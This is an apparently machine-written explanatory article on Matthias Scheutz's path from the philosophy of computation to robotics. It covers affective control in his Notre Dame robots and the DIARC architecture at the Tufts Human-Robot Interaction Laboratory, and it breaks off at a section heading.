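# The Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory and the research path of Matthias Scheutz

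## How did Matthias Scheutz come from philosophy to robotics?

Matthias Scheutz is a professor of cognitive and computer science at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. Human-robot interaction, or HRI, is the study and design of robots that work and communicate with people. Tufts University says the laboratory aims to let people instruct robots in ordinary language and talk with them about their performance and decisions. The robots should also learn from people on the spot when they lack knowledge, and justify their actions by citing norms, the rules a community shares about what is required, permitted or forbidden. An example in Tufts University's *The Human-Robot Connection* is a robot that knows how to make pancakes and is then told to use soy milk. It has to change that part of the skill immediately, without forgetting the old recipe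 or damaging its other skills.

Scheutz reached this work by way of six posts and places of study:

- University of Vienna: doctorate in philosophy, 1995
- Indiana University: joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science, 1999
- University of Birmingham, England: postdoctoral researcher with Aaron Sloman, probably around 2000
- University of Notre Dame: director of the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory, at some point after 2002 and perhaps earlier
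- Indiana University again, on the faculty: dates uncertain
- Tufts University: his present post

Only the dates of his two doctorates are firm. Tufts University's profile page, *Matthias Scheutz*, and a Georgia Tech speaker biography agree on them. The Birmingham date is a guess based on a talk that Sloman first gave in September 2000, with a credit to Scheutz on its slides. The source for Notre Dame is an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, which must be later than 2002 because it mentions a book from that year. The European Forum Alpbach lists him as a Tufts professor who was also an adjunct at Indiana's School of Informatics and Computing, also without dates.

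Scheutz trained in engineering as well as philosophy in Vienna, which suggests that he did not come to machines late. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists master's degrees in philosophy and formal logic from the University of Vienna, one in computer engineering from the Vienna University of Technology, and one in computer science from Indiana. None of these biographies gives the title or supervisor of either dissertation, but his papers from 1999 onwards show clearly what problem concerned him.

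### Putnam's rock

Computationalism is the view that mental states and processes are computational. It is attractive for artificial intelligence because, if running the right computation is enough for having a mind, then a machine that runs it has one. But mathematicians define a computation abstractly, as a set of states with rules for passing from one to the next, while a brain or a laptop is a physical object. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out. The mathematical theory of computation does not cover this relation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems*, so philosophers have to work out separately what it consists in.

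The obvious proposal is a mapping. Pair the physical states of the system with the states of the computation, and check that whenever the computation passes from one state to another, the physical system passes between the matching physical states. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed something of this kind in the 1960s. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. Every ordinary open physical system, he concluded, implements every finite automaton. (An open system is one that its surroundings can influence; a finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for what follows each.)

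Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates Putnam's argument with a rock and an automaton that has no input and alternates forever between two states, A and B. Putnam needs the rock never to be in exactly the same total physical state twice. He gets this from physics, since radiation from some natural clock is always reaching the rock and changing it slightly. Each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore has its own range of physical states, s1 to s7, with no overlap. We can then define a physical state *a* as "being in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and a physical state *b* as "being in s2 or s4 or s6". During those seven minutes the rock goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*. If we map *a* onto A and *b* onto B, the rock has run the automaton.

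The same argument works for objects other than the rock and for automata with more than two states. For a more complicated automaton, one works out the sequence of states it would go through and labels the object's states to match. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir argues that if implementing a certain automaton is enough for having a mind, then almost everything has a mind. Worse, a person's brain implements infinitely many other organisations at the same time, so that person should have all possible minds at once.

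Chalmers objects to how Putnam treats the transitions between states. He does not object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is just a list and no real state, because he thinks nobody has an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support that objection, and whether something has a mind ought to be an objective matter. For the rock to implement the automaton, it has to be true that the rock *would* go from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*. Putnam showed only that it did so on one occasion. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state with no label. Putnam did argue that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but only by imagining an omniscient mathematician who also knows what is happening at the rock's boundary during that next minute. Chalmers calls this illegitimate, and he seems right, because knowing what happens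 at the boundary is close to being told the answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an everyday version of the same objection. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If these are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock appears to be running a simple circuit that flips its output at every step. But a rock at temperature T in the evening may well not go on to T+1, because the change is caused by the sun rather than by the rock being at T.

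Chalmers finds a second gap. Putnam matched the rock to a single run of the automaton, but the automaton's table of rules also covers states that it may never visit on that run. Suppose the table says that C leads to D. A rock that has spent its seven minutes alternating between *a* and *b* has no physical states assigned to C or D, so nothing makes it true that the rock would have gone to D if it had been in C.

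Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet both of his objections. It can do so with a clock, a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets. (Marks on a rock would do for a dial.) When the dial is at 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we label them C, D, E and so on. The system would then have gone to D if it had been in C, because "being in C" means having the dial at 2 and the clock at its first tick. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input, and most physical systems probably have both parts.

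As well as reliable transitions, Chalmers requires the physical system to divide into separate components, each of which maps onto a component of the formal machine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary. A state of the whole rock that somebody has merely labelled "C" has no such components.

### Functions in place of states

Chalmers kept the matching of physical to formal states and tightened it, but Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, wanted to give it up. He argued that this view of implementation, combined with the standard notions of computation, could not overcome Putnam's theorem. He replaced "computation" and "implementation" with a single notion, the realization of a function, which he developed from physical theories. He then added practical constraints until the notion singled out what he called digital systems, which are physical systems that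 people could use and possibly build.

A circuit that adds numbers roughly illustrates the difference. On the state-to-state view, one tries to match the circuit's internal states to those in the table of some automaton. To find out whether the circuit realizes addition, one can instead start from quantities that physics already recognises, such as the voltages on its input and output wires. One then checks whether, under the laws that govern the circuit, the input voltages for 2 and 3 produce the output voltage for 5, and likewise for other pairs of numbers.

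The usability requirement seems to be the strongest objection to the claim that the rock computes. Whoever labels the rock's minutes has to work out the sequence ABABABA first and then fit the labels to whatever physical states turn up, so they never get an answer from the rock that they did not already have. This argument is an inference from the idea of a usable system and does not appear in Scheutz's abstract. The requirement may also create a problem, because usability seems to depend on the people who might use a system, and nobody designed brains for use. A philosopher who shares Chalmers's view that having a mind is an objective matter may want a firmer criterion.

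The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Scheutz's papers with Chalmers's under "causal accounts", which require one physical state to cause the next. The label is accurate, but it doesn't show how differently the two men began.

In *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, Scheutz (2001) returned to the concept of implementation and defined it formally using bisimulation, a relation that holds between two systems when each can match every step the other takes. A machine that cycles through four states labeled A, B, A, B is bisimilar to a machine with two states, even though their states do not correspond one to one. The computation a system implements therefore does not determine how complex its causal structure is. Scheutz thought this was harmless for computationalism but had unclear consequences for functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

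### A successor to computationalism, and two unimpressed reviewers

Other critics objected that computationalism, by defining computation in purely abstract, syntactic terms, ignores that a cognitive system has a body and has to act in real time in a real world. Scheutz (2002), in *Computationalism: New Directions*, a collection he edited for MIT Press, accepted much of this criticism without abandoning computationalism. Real computers, like minds, have to deal with embodiment, interaction, physical implementation and meaning, so the book was meant to lay the groundwork for a successor notion of computation that includes these. His introduction is titled "Computationalism: the next generation". The other contributors were Brian Cantwell Smith, Jack Copeland, Aaron Sloman, Philip Agre, Stevan Harnad and John Haugeland.

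DeJohn and Dietrich reviewed the book in *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!* They define computationalism as the hypothesis that cognition is best explained as the algorithmic execution of Turing-computable functions, which are those that Alan Turing's simple symbol-processing machine could compute. They consider it a framework for research rather than a theory of mind. It leaves open what kind of representations a mind uses and what kind of hardware it runs on. Cognitive science still lacks good theories of perception, concepts and much else, and they think critics blame computationalism for this because it is the only part of the field robust enough to attack.

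The reviewers call the book "new flirtations with the Dark Side". Smith wants a theory of computation to do justice to the whole of computing practice, which the reviewers say moves the goalposts "clear out to the parking lot". Copeland suggests that the mind may be a machine that can do more than any Turing machine. The reviewers answer that no test could ever distinguish such a machine from a large Turing machine, so the idea is useless to scientists. They accept that computationalism could turn out false, for example if a cognitive system routinely and quickly solved arbitrarily large instances of the travelling salesman problem, the hard task of finding the shortest route through many cities.

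DeJohn and Dietrich discuss three of the seven essays and say little about Scheutz's introduction beyond making fun of its comparison with *Star Trek*. Their point about frameworks is good, since their definition doesn't rule out bodies or deadlines. But they also say that to explain a system computationally, we must be able to interpret its first state as the input, its last as the output and the states in between as steps on the way. Putnam's rock can be interpreted in just this way. They could reply that cognitive scientists start from behaviour that needs explaining, and that nobody needs ABABABA to explain a rock. That reply is probably enough for a working scientist, but it doesn't settle whether the rock has a mind, which was the problem Putnam had raised.

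### What Sloman added

The reviewers were kindest to Sloman, who argued in his essay that Turing machines are irrelevant to artificial intelligence. He said that computers did not develop from Turing's mathematics and are above all engines for acquiring, storing, analysing, transforming and using information. DeJohn and Dietrich agreed with much of this but insisted that Turing machines still provide an abstract description of such an engine.

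Wyatt, Petters and Hogg list Scheutz among Sloman's former postdocs in *From Animals to Robots and Back*, a 2014 collection in Sloman's honour. Sloman is a philosopher who spent a year in Edinburgh in 1972 and came away convinced that AI was the best way to do philosophy. He approaches the mind as a designer would, by asking what one would have to build to reproduce a given phenomenon. The answer is usually an architecture, meaning how an agent's components, such as perception, language, goals and action, are organised and how information passes between them.

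Sloman applied this method to affect, the family of evaluative states that includes moods and emotions. One can study some perceptual abilities by looking at one part of a system alone, but Sloman thought an emotion was better understood as a global state of the whole agent. On his view, to understand love or grief one has to show how an architecture for a complete agent could produce it, and words like "emotion" become clear only relative to an architecture. For example, a grieving person may lose control of their attention, which requires one component that normally directs attention and another that can interrupt it. An agent with neither component has no such control to lose, and the question of whether it grieves has no definite meaning until someone specifies which components it does have.

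The same approach can help a designer avoid claiming too easily that a robot has emotions. In his chapter of the 2014 collection, Dean Petters distinguishes shallow models of emotion, which explain a narrow set of phenomena, from deep models, which must explain a much broader set. A sad face and a slow voice might be enough for a shallow model of sadness in a robot, but a deep model would also have to explain how sadness affects the rest of the robot's processing.

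Scheutz clearly did not drop the philosophical question of implementation when he took up engineering. Sloman (2000) thanks him and Ron Chrisley for "much help" in *Supervenience, Implementation and Virtual Machines*, a talk that Sloman rewrote in 2007. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as running software, as an operating system does, and supervenience means that nothing can change at a higher level without some change at the lower level it depends on. Scheutz had been directing robotics laboratories for years by the time of the 2014 collection, and his own chapter in it is also about virtual machines. As Wyatt and colleagues present it, he treats the mind-body problem as one case of a more general problem of implementation.

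Scheutz's biographies don't explain why he moved from philosophy to robotics, so the reasons can only be inferred. His view that an account of computation should single out systems people can build and use would have given him some reason to build one. Robot designers also have to deal with embodiment, interaction and real time, the neglected topics of the 2002 volume. Sloman's view of affect is perhaps the most direct link. If claims about emotion make sense only relative to an architecture, a good way to test them is to build the architecture and see how the agent behaves. Scheutz's engineering degree from Vienna would have made the move easier.

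At Notre Dame, Scheutz studied how useful affective states are for controlling an agent's behaviour and how far simple affective states can evolve, according to his Lifeboat Foundation biography. He also looked for the conditions under which affect stops being beneficial, for example in comparison with an agent that controls itself by deliberation alone. To make that comparison, he needed working agents of both kinds. He went on to develop DIARC, an architecture for his robots, and has worked on it for more than twenty years, according to the Robotics Summit.

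## What did his Notre Dame laboratory learn about affect in robots?

Scheutz was at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana by 2001, when he gave it as his address in *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*. His co-workers in the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory there included Paul Schermerhorn, James Kramer and Christopher Middendorff. Affect might help a machine control itself with little computation, or make it easier for people to work with. Almost all of the laboratory's evidence for the first benefit came from simulations, and most of its evidence for the second came from one small experiment with a robot.

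### Foragers with and without plans

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, a later review of his simulations, Scheutz proposed dividing an agent's performance by the resources it takes to run the agent. He was answering an objection he had raised himself, that if programmers already have an algorithm that makes the best possible decisions, adding a mood can only make the decisions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chess program searches many moves ahead and wins 60 games using 30 units of computing, while another picks its moves by something like frustration or pleasure and wins 40 games using 10 units. The second program wins fewer games, but it wins four per unit of computing and the first wins only two. This measure suits animals, which have to find the energy to run their brains, better than it suits robots whose computers have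 power to spare.

Scheutz and Logan (2001), in *Affective versus Deliberative Agent Control*, made a comparison of this kind. The agents lived on an unlimited two-dimensional surface, where they had to find food in order to survive and reproduce. In each cycle of the simulation every agent sensed its surroundings and chose an action, and the program then carried out all the actions at once. Three kinds of agent took part:

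- Reactive agents moved as if food pulled on them with a fixed strength.
- In affective agents the strength of the pull varied. A simple feedback circuit compared the agent's energy with a desired level and raised the pull as energy fell, which Scheutz called a "hunger-like" state.
- Deliberative agents planned routes that would take them to food more efficiently.

In this study and two related ones, simple planning did not improve overall performance, and it looked even worse once the researchers accounted for the processing it required.

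In other simulations Scheutz let the pulls themselves evolve. In the review, he reported that hunger-like and thirst-like control appeared in every run. A fear-like state, which moves an agent away from others, was also likely to evolve, but an anger-like state, which moves it towards them, was not. In the abstract of the 2001 paper, however, he had described both fear and anger as very likely to evolve in certain environments.

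Affective control did not always perform best. In 2004 Scheutz and Schermerhorn studied agents that competed for the same food and had to decide whether to fight or leave. Some agents kept a tally of how often they had won or lost and used it to settle who should get the next item. More of these agents survived than of any other kind, including agents with a fixed tendency to avoid or seek conflict. Keeping a tally takes very few resources, so the result still fits the general idea that simple control can be good enough, but it counts against the narrower idea that the simple control has to be affective. Scheutz also acknowledged that most of these studies used a single overall figure for cost, and he wanted to repeat them with separate costs for having a component, running it and changing it.

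Calling any of these states "fear" needs some justification. In *Agents with or without Emotions?*, Scheutz (2002) criticised AI researchers who named a machine's internal states after human emotions without arguing that the two had anything in common. A programmer can easily write an automaton in which a state labelled "disappointment" leads to one labelled "sadness", but Scheutz objected that this copies a high-level pattern of causes and loses what the lower-level causes would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers had made much the same objection about Putnam's rock. Scheutz proposed defining an emotion by its function in a specified class of architectures, which is close to Sloman's view.

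### DIARC and the software under it

DIARC stands for "distributed integrated affect, reflection and cognition". Scheutz, Schermerhorn and colleagues (2005), in *Toward Affective Cognitive Robots for Human-Robot Interaction*, gave affect a central place in it because a robot that talks with people needs many components that work differently. Vision, speech, planning and movement run at different speeds and represent the world in different ways. These components can receive information about changes outside the robot through sensors, but a planner may also need to influence the rest of the system when nothing outside has changed. It can do this through an affective state, which can change the robot's goals, the action it picks and what it learns.

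They illustrated this with an imaginary robot waiter. The bartender is late with a customer's Manhattan, and the robot enters a state of fear that the customer will shout at it. The fear gives it the goal of scolding the bartender. When the customer smiles and praises the drink, the robot's relief cancels that goal, and its gratitude leads it to say thank you.

The real robot was much less capable. It was a wheeled Peoplebot made by ActivMedia, with a movable camera, a laser range finder, sonar, microphones, speakers and two laptops. In a simplified waiter task, it had to find a person, chat, take a drink order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it back. How long it chatted depended on a variable called "happiness", which changed with the topic and with how well the robot could interpret the person's speech. It processed the spoken request correctly in only about one run in five, and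 in those runs it completed the task. Scheutz and colleagues thought robots were still too unreliable for anyone to measure whether affective control helped them.

The group ran DIARC's components on ADE, the Architecture Development Environment, which is written in Java. DIARC specifies what the components are and how information passes between them, while ADE starts them, connects them and spreads them over several computers. Each component registers with a central directory and sends it a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show it is still working. In *DIARC*, Schermerhorn, Kramer and colleagues described what happens if the laptop that handles speech recognition drops off the network. The robot can no longer understand commands, so the component that controls its actions stops the motors. The directory detects the missing heartbeat and restarts speech recognition on another computer with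 a microphone. The components then reconnect, and the motors come back on.

The group added automatic recovery after problems in 2005, when it entered the robot, under the name ND-Rudy, in the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) competition. *First Steps toward Natural Human-Like HRI*, by Scheutz, Schermerhorn and colleagues, describes what went wrong. Rudy was supposed to approach people and start conversations. Its laser mistook tablecloth ruffles for legs and could not distinguish the front of a leg from the back, so Rudy sometimes addressed people from behind. Speech recognition mostly failed in the noisy hall, and Rudy ended conversations because it treated the lack of intelligible words as silence. At one point during the judging, the team had to type to it on a laptop.

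At the 2006 competition the robot's base failed, which left it without drive motors or its onboard computer. It could compete in only two of seven categories, using head movements and spoken answers, but it won the technical award for understanding language and carrying out actions.

### Mood and the choice of goals

A robot with several goals has to decide which to pursue first. Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer (2006), in *The Utility of Affect Expression in Natural Language Interactions in Joint Human-Robot Tasks*, set out how DIARC did this. It gave each goal a priority and recalculated the priorities periodically:

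- Urgency: U = (TA − TR)/TA, where TA is the time allotted to the goal and TR is the time remaining. Urgency rises from 0 towards 1 as the deadline approaches.
- Importance: I = B·AP − C·AN, where B is the benefit of achieving the goal and C is the cost of the actions it requires. AP is the robot's positive mood and AN its negative mood, each between 0 and 1.
- Priority: P = U·I. The robot works on the goal with the highest priority.

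The two moods are separate quantities, so both can be high at once. AP rises when the robot parses a sentence or finishes a task. AN rises when it fails to recognise a word, when something interrupts a movement or when it detects stress in a person's voice. Both fade with time. The level of each mood, *act*, changes at the rate *trig* − *act*·(*trig* + *dec*), where *trig* is 1 when a relevant event occurs and 0 otherwise, and *dec* is the rate of decay. With a decay rate of 0.1, a mood at a level of 0.5 rises by 0.45 in a time step with an event and falls by 0.05 in a step without one.

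In an invented example, a robot has two goals. Goal 1 is to deliver a package, which is valuable but takes many resources, and two thirds of the allotted time has gone. Goal 2 is to answer a question, which is less valuable but takes few resources, and one third of the time has gone. AP is 0.6 and AN is 0.2 in a good mood, while AP is 0.3 and AN is 0.8 in a bad mood.

| | B | C | U | P in a good mood | P in a bad mood |
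|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: deliver the package | 10 | 4 | 2/3 | 3.47 | −0.13 |
| Goal 2: answer the question | 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

In the good mood, the importance of goal 1 is 10 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 5.2, and multiplying by 2/3 gives 3.47. In the bad mood, its importance is 10 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the robot answers the question first. A goal has positive importance only if B/C is greater than AN/AP, which is about 2.7 in the bad mood. Goal 2 meets this condition with a B/C of 4, but goal 1 does not because its B/C is only 2.5.

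The formula has some odd consequences. If both moods fade to zero, every goal has zero importance and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. If a goal's importance is negative, an approaching deadline lowers its priority instead of raising it. In later work, Scheutz and Schermerhorn used mood only to adjust an ordinary estimate of expected benefit, so a robot in a neutral mood compares benefits with costs. In one of their examples, a robot keeps asking for directions in a noisy place. Each failure raises its negative mood until asking no longer seems worthwhile, and some of this pessimism remains the next time it considers asking. Scheutz called such moods a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records, because an unrelated failure can also make the robot pessimistic. They are similar to the tally of wins and losses that had done so well in the simulations.

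It is also doubtful how much DIARC depended on mood in practice. For the 2006 competition, Schermerhorn and colleagues described a priority formula that multiplied benefit minus cost by urgency and did not include mood. When Scheutz and colleagues published the version with moods, the experiment in their paper was about the robot's voice, and they were still working on a separate study to demonstrate its effect on the robot's choices.

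### A frightened robot and 24 students

In the experiment, a person and the robot played a game about exploring a planet, in a room of about five metres by six. They had to find a place from which to transmit data to an orbiting spacecraft. Only the robot could read the simulated signal strength, and only the person could decide where to go, by giving spoken commands such as "turn right" or "take a reading". The signal peaked in six places but was strong enough for transmission at only two of them. After one minute the robot announced that its battery was somewhat low. After two minutes it said that one minute was left, and after three the task had failed.

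The participants were 24 male students of computer science and engineering, and there were three conditions:

- Control: the robot's voice stayed neutral throughout.
- Self: the voice expressed the robot's own stress, which came from the urgency of its most pressing goal. It sounded more frightened after the first battery warning and more frightened again after the second.
- Other: after the first minute, the voice became frightened for a while whenever the robot detected stress in the person's voice. It did this by counting how many words the person spoke at a higher pitch than their own calm average.

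The battery warnings worked as intended, raising participants' average rating of their own stress from 3.70 to 5.67. But task completion times did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.106). Scheutz and colleagues then combined the two groups with an affective voice and found a significant difference in completion time between them and the control group (p = 0.038). Success rates also differed significantly across the three groups (p < 0.01). The researchers concluded that expressing affect at the right time can improve a team's performance.

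This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. Combining the groups was reasonable, since the hypothesis covered both kinds of affective voice, but the paper presents it as a remedy for the small sample after the first test had failed. After a standard correction for two tests, the p-value of 0.038 would no longer count as significant. The result for success is stronger, but the researchers analyzed this yes-or-no outcome in very small groups using analysis of variance, which is designed for measurements on a scale. An exact test would have been safer. The copy on the laboratory's website gives no average times or success rates for the groups, so its readers can't tell how large the benefit was.

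The groups were not fully random either. The researchers originally assigned seven people to each, but they moved some from the "other" group to the control group because those people had finished before the robot was allowed to sound frightened, or because the robot had detected no stress. They then recruited three more participants. The moves probably worked against the hypothesis, because they took quick finishers out of an affective group and made the control group look faster. But if some of the people who showed no stress had run out of time, moving them would have made the control group look worse. The researchers report no such moves from the "self" group, where anyone who finished within the first minute would also have heard only a neutral voice. Any such people would have made the frightened voice look more helpful than it was.

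Even if the benefit was real, fear may not have been the cause. The researchers made the voice sound frightened by raising its pitch, adding a tremble and speeding it up. A robot that reports its readings faster saves its partner some time, which could matter in a three-minute task. A fast but calm voice would have been a useful fourth condition.

The group later reported on 50 participants, who heard the robot speak either in an affective voice that followed its own stress or in a neutral one. *First Steps* cited the earlier paper for the finding that the affective group was faster and gave no new completion times, so it extended that study rather than replicating it. Scheutz and colleagues looked instead at what people thought of the robot. Participants who heard the frightened voice tended to agree that the robot had become stressed, while those who heard the neutral voice did not (p =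 0.008), although the robot gave both groups the same battery warnings. The affective group also reported feeling somewhat more stressed themselves after the warning, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.075).

Among people who heard the neutral voice, those who felt more stressed also thought the robot was more stressed (a correlation of 0.6). There was no significant correlation among those who heard the frightened voice. Scheutz and colleagues suggested that people project their own stress onto a robot when its voice doesn't indicate its state, and that an expressive voice helps them judge that state better. This seems plausible, and it may explain why people would hurry or try to help. Designers could also use an expressive voice to put pressure on people.

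Schermerhorn and Scheutz published further studies of robots in team tasks in 2009 and 2011. The 2011 study tried to separate the effects of a robot's affect, body and autonomy. In his review, Scheutz cited both as early work on how moods interact with goals and decisions in real robots, an area in which the laboratory had so far compared only a small range of architectures.

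## How was the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts set up?

Scheutz returned from Notre Dame to Indiana University, this time as a professor, and then moved to Tufts. His Notre Dame group was still competing with its robot in 2006. Neurotree, a website that records who supervised whom, lists two doctoral students, Jack Harris and Richard Veale, as starting with him at Indiana in 2008. He was certainly there in spring 2009, when IU Cognitive Science's *Robotics Open House* (2009) invited visitors to see his group's robots on the eighth floor of Eigenmann Hall. By 2012 he was an associate professor at Tufts. According to the 2018 Tufts Now article *My Robot, My Friend?*, he came to develop the university's Cognitive Science Program.

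The laboratory's present name may date from the move. The 2009 invitation mentions only the "Cognitive Science Robotics groups" of Scheutz and his colleague Randall Beer. By 2013 the name "Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory" covered people at both universities. *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture* uses it for Scheutz, Gordon Briggs, Evan Krause and Tom Williams at Tufts and for Rehj Cantrell and Richard Veale at Indiana.

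For a few years, the laboratory was split between Tufts and Indiana. Veale remained an Indiana student until 2014, and Harris went to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Paul Schermerhorn, who had worked with Scheutz since Notre Dame, gave the Tufts laboratory as his affiliation in 2013 but still used an Indiana e-mail address. DIARC and ADE moved to Tufts with Scheutz, though ADE now stood for "Agent Development Environment".

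It is less clear which robots moved to Tufts. The robots at the Indiana open house included a friendly humanoid called CRAMER and a Segway platform that followed commands in ordinary language. Cindy, the Tufts group's best-known early robot, also had two wheels and may have used the same base, though this is a guess.

### Fetching something unfamiliar

The robot Cindy was a tall metal frame with motorised arms and an oversized white plastic head. Tufts Now's *What Would R2-D2 Do?*, from 2012, describes a video in which Cindy has to find a first-aid kit in an otherwise empty room. Cindy replies that it doesn't know what one looks like. A graduate student explains that the kit is a white box with a red cross. The robot spots the box across the room, takes it by the handle and turns towards the door.

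To do this, a robot has to notice that it lacks some knowledge, work out what is missing, ask for it, and make the answer usable by its cameras and arms. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues (2019) traced a similar exchange through the software in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*. A person tells a robot to pick up a knife by the handle. The robot can recognise knives but does not know the word "handle".

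1. The speech recogniser detects a word outside its vocabulary and gives it the label UT1.
2. The parser, which turns sentences into logical expressions, infers from the grammar that UT1 is part of the knife. It produces the command pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)).
3. The dialogue manager takes this as a literal command, has the robot answer "OK" and passes on the goal.
4. The goal manager starts the action and asks the vision component where to grip UT1. The vision component has no description of UT1, so the search fails, and the robot asks what a handle is.
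5. The person replies that the handle is the orange part of the knife. The belief component stores this as a fact about how UT1 looks and notifies the vision component.
6. The person repeats the command. The vision component now looks for the orange part of the knife and finds places to grip it, and the robot picks up the knife.

The robot's first "OK" is premature, because no component looks for the handle until the action has started.

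The first-aid kit needs a longer description, which the vision component has to break into parts. The component keeps a list of what it can recognise, written as logical terms such as red(X), mug(X) and on(X,Y). When someone defines a new object, it has to match every part of the definition to a term on the list. It can then assemble a search in which some programs find candidate objects, others check their colour or shape, and a final one tracks the objects that pass.

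This is why a single sentence is enough to teach the robot a new object. The robot recombines abilities it already has, so the student's explanation would have been useless if the vision software could not recognise a cross. The empty room must also have helped, since it contained nothing else that could be mistaken for a white box.

Krause, by then the laboratory's assistant director, told Tufts Now that Cindy might be able to report that one person was talking and another was writing something down, without inferring that this was an interview. The article's writer thought robots might need decades to reach that level. General-purpose AI models could interpret such scenes by the mid-2020s, which probably helps explain what the laboratory is working on now.

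### What changed between 2013 and 2019

After the 2005 robot competition, Scheutz and his co-workers conceded that none of the robots there, including their own, could show or recognise intent. Much of their 2013 overview is about fixing this problem. They gave DIARC rules for recognising that "Could you get me a coffee?" is a request, although it is grammatically a question about ability. They also wrote rules for small words, such as "yet", that reveal what a speaker believes. Someone who asks "are you at the store yet?" presumably thinks the listener is supposed to go there.

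They also connected language to vision more tightly. The robot begins to search the scene when it hears the start of a noun phrase and narrows the search with each further word. If someone asks for "the red block" and the cameras find two, the robot can point out that there is more than one. Another component keeps a map and adds places that the robot has only heard about. When a person mentions a door, for example, the robot assumes a room is attached to it.

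By 2019 the group required every component to handle an "open world", in which some of the relevant objects, places and words are unknown at the start. One of its algorithms, POWER, identifies what a phrase refers to. It searches through possible matches, calculates how probable each one is and drops those below a threshold. If no suitable match is left, it sets aside one of the things it was trying to identify and searches again. For example, if someone mentions "the box in the storeroom" and the robot has a record of the storeroom but not of a box there, POWER can set the box aside, identify the storeroom, and create a record of a box that the robot has not yet seen.

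The 2019 version also reasons about how to handle an object depending on the context. Its rules have the form *f* ∧ *c* ⇒ *a*, where *f* is what the robot perceives, *c* is the context and *a* is the action available. If the robot sees a knife and is about to use it, it should hold the handle, but if it is about to hand the knife to someone, it should hold the blade. Each rule has a confidence interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. An interval of [1, 1] means the rule is certainly true, and [0, 1] means the robot has no information about whether it is true. A single probability of 0.5 could represent either complete ignorance or evenly balanced evidence, but the intervals distinguish them as [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.5]. The robot acts on a conclusion only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which can vary with the context.

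The group also added a way for robots to share components. They demonstrated it with two small Nao humanoids called Dempster and Shafer, after the founders of the mathematical theory behind those intervals. Both robots use the same speech, language, belief and goal components and differ only in the components that run their bodies. When a person says, "Dempster, tell Shafer to stand," the shared goal manager gives Dempster the goal of telling Shafer to stand. This produces a new goal for Shafer, which stands up without Dempster needing to send it a message.

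Steven Karol, a Tufts trustee, told Tufts University that he saw something similar on a visit to the laboratory. One robot followed spoken instructions and then instantly "trained" a second robot to do the same tasks. The first robot did this by sharing its programming, which isn't training in the usual sense. Copying still has a great advantage over human teaching, provided that the second robot can carry out the same basic movements, but robots that share their beliefs will also share any mistaken ones.

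### How DIARC differs from Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are long-established cognitive architectures that researchers have used mainly to model human thinking and general problem solving. Each was built around a production system, a set of if-then rules that a central interpreter applies in repeated cycles. In ACT-R, a cycle takes 50 milliseconds by default, and the other modules exchange information with the central rules through buffers.

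DIARC has no central interpreter or common cycle. Each component can have its own kind of memory and way of learning, as long as it exchanges messages in a shared logical format. Every component must also represent positive and negative affect, which Soar and ACT-R do not require. In the simplest case, this is a measure of how well the component is working, so "affect" can now mean something much simpler than the fear and happiness of the Notre Dame robots.

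The difference in timing matters for a robot that moves. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn (2013), in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, described a robot that crashes into an obstacle while still reasoning about how best to avoid it, because nothing has stopped the motors. They still wanted the reasoning, so they built ACT-R and another cognitive architecture, ICARUS, into DIARC as components.

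DIARC turns the raw sensor data into simple descriptions, such as a doorway two metres straight ahead. The cognitive architecture can request information about particular kinds of object, and DIARC can interrupt with anything urgent. The two exchange goals, and the cognitive architecture may reject those it receives. However, DIARC may already be steering around an obstacle without having notified the cognitive architecture, so the two can issue conflicting commands. The researchers tried both combinations on a wheeled Pioneer robot that explored an office, and evaluated them only qualitatively.

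Scheutz and colleagues call DIARC an "architecture scheme", a template that becomes a particular architecture once someone chooses and connects the components. This flexibility is useful to engineers but makes DIARC hard to test as a theory, because if a DIARC robot fails, its designers can replace a component and still call the result DIARC. ACT-R, by contrast, includes claims about how people think, and measurements of people can count against those claims.

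Most of the evidence in the 2019 overview concerns particular robots and components. The knife and Nao examples are video demonstrations without success rates. The group had tested ADE's recovery from faults during experiments with people, and it had fitted a DIARC model of language-guided visual search to human data. Its user studies found that people make indirect requests of robots about as often as they do of other people. Participants, especially women, preferred polite robots. Participants also found it creepier when robots exchanged information silently than when the robots spoke aloud.

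These studies give good reasons to build indirect speech and manners into a robot. They are weak evidence for DIARC itself, because some of the robots were remotely controlled and another architecture could presumably have produced the same polite sentences. A stronger test would compare DIARC with a rival architecture on the same robot and tasks, but the overview reports no such comparison.

### Degrees, money and a company

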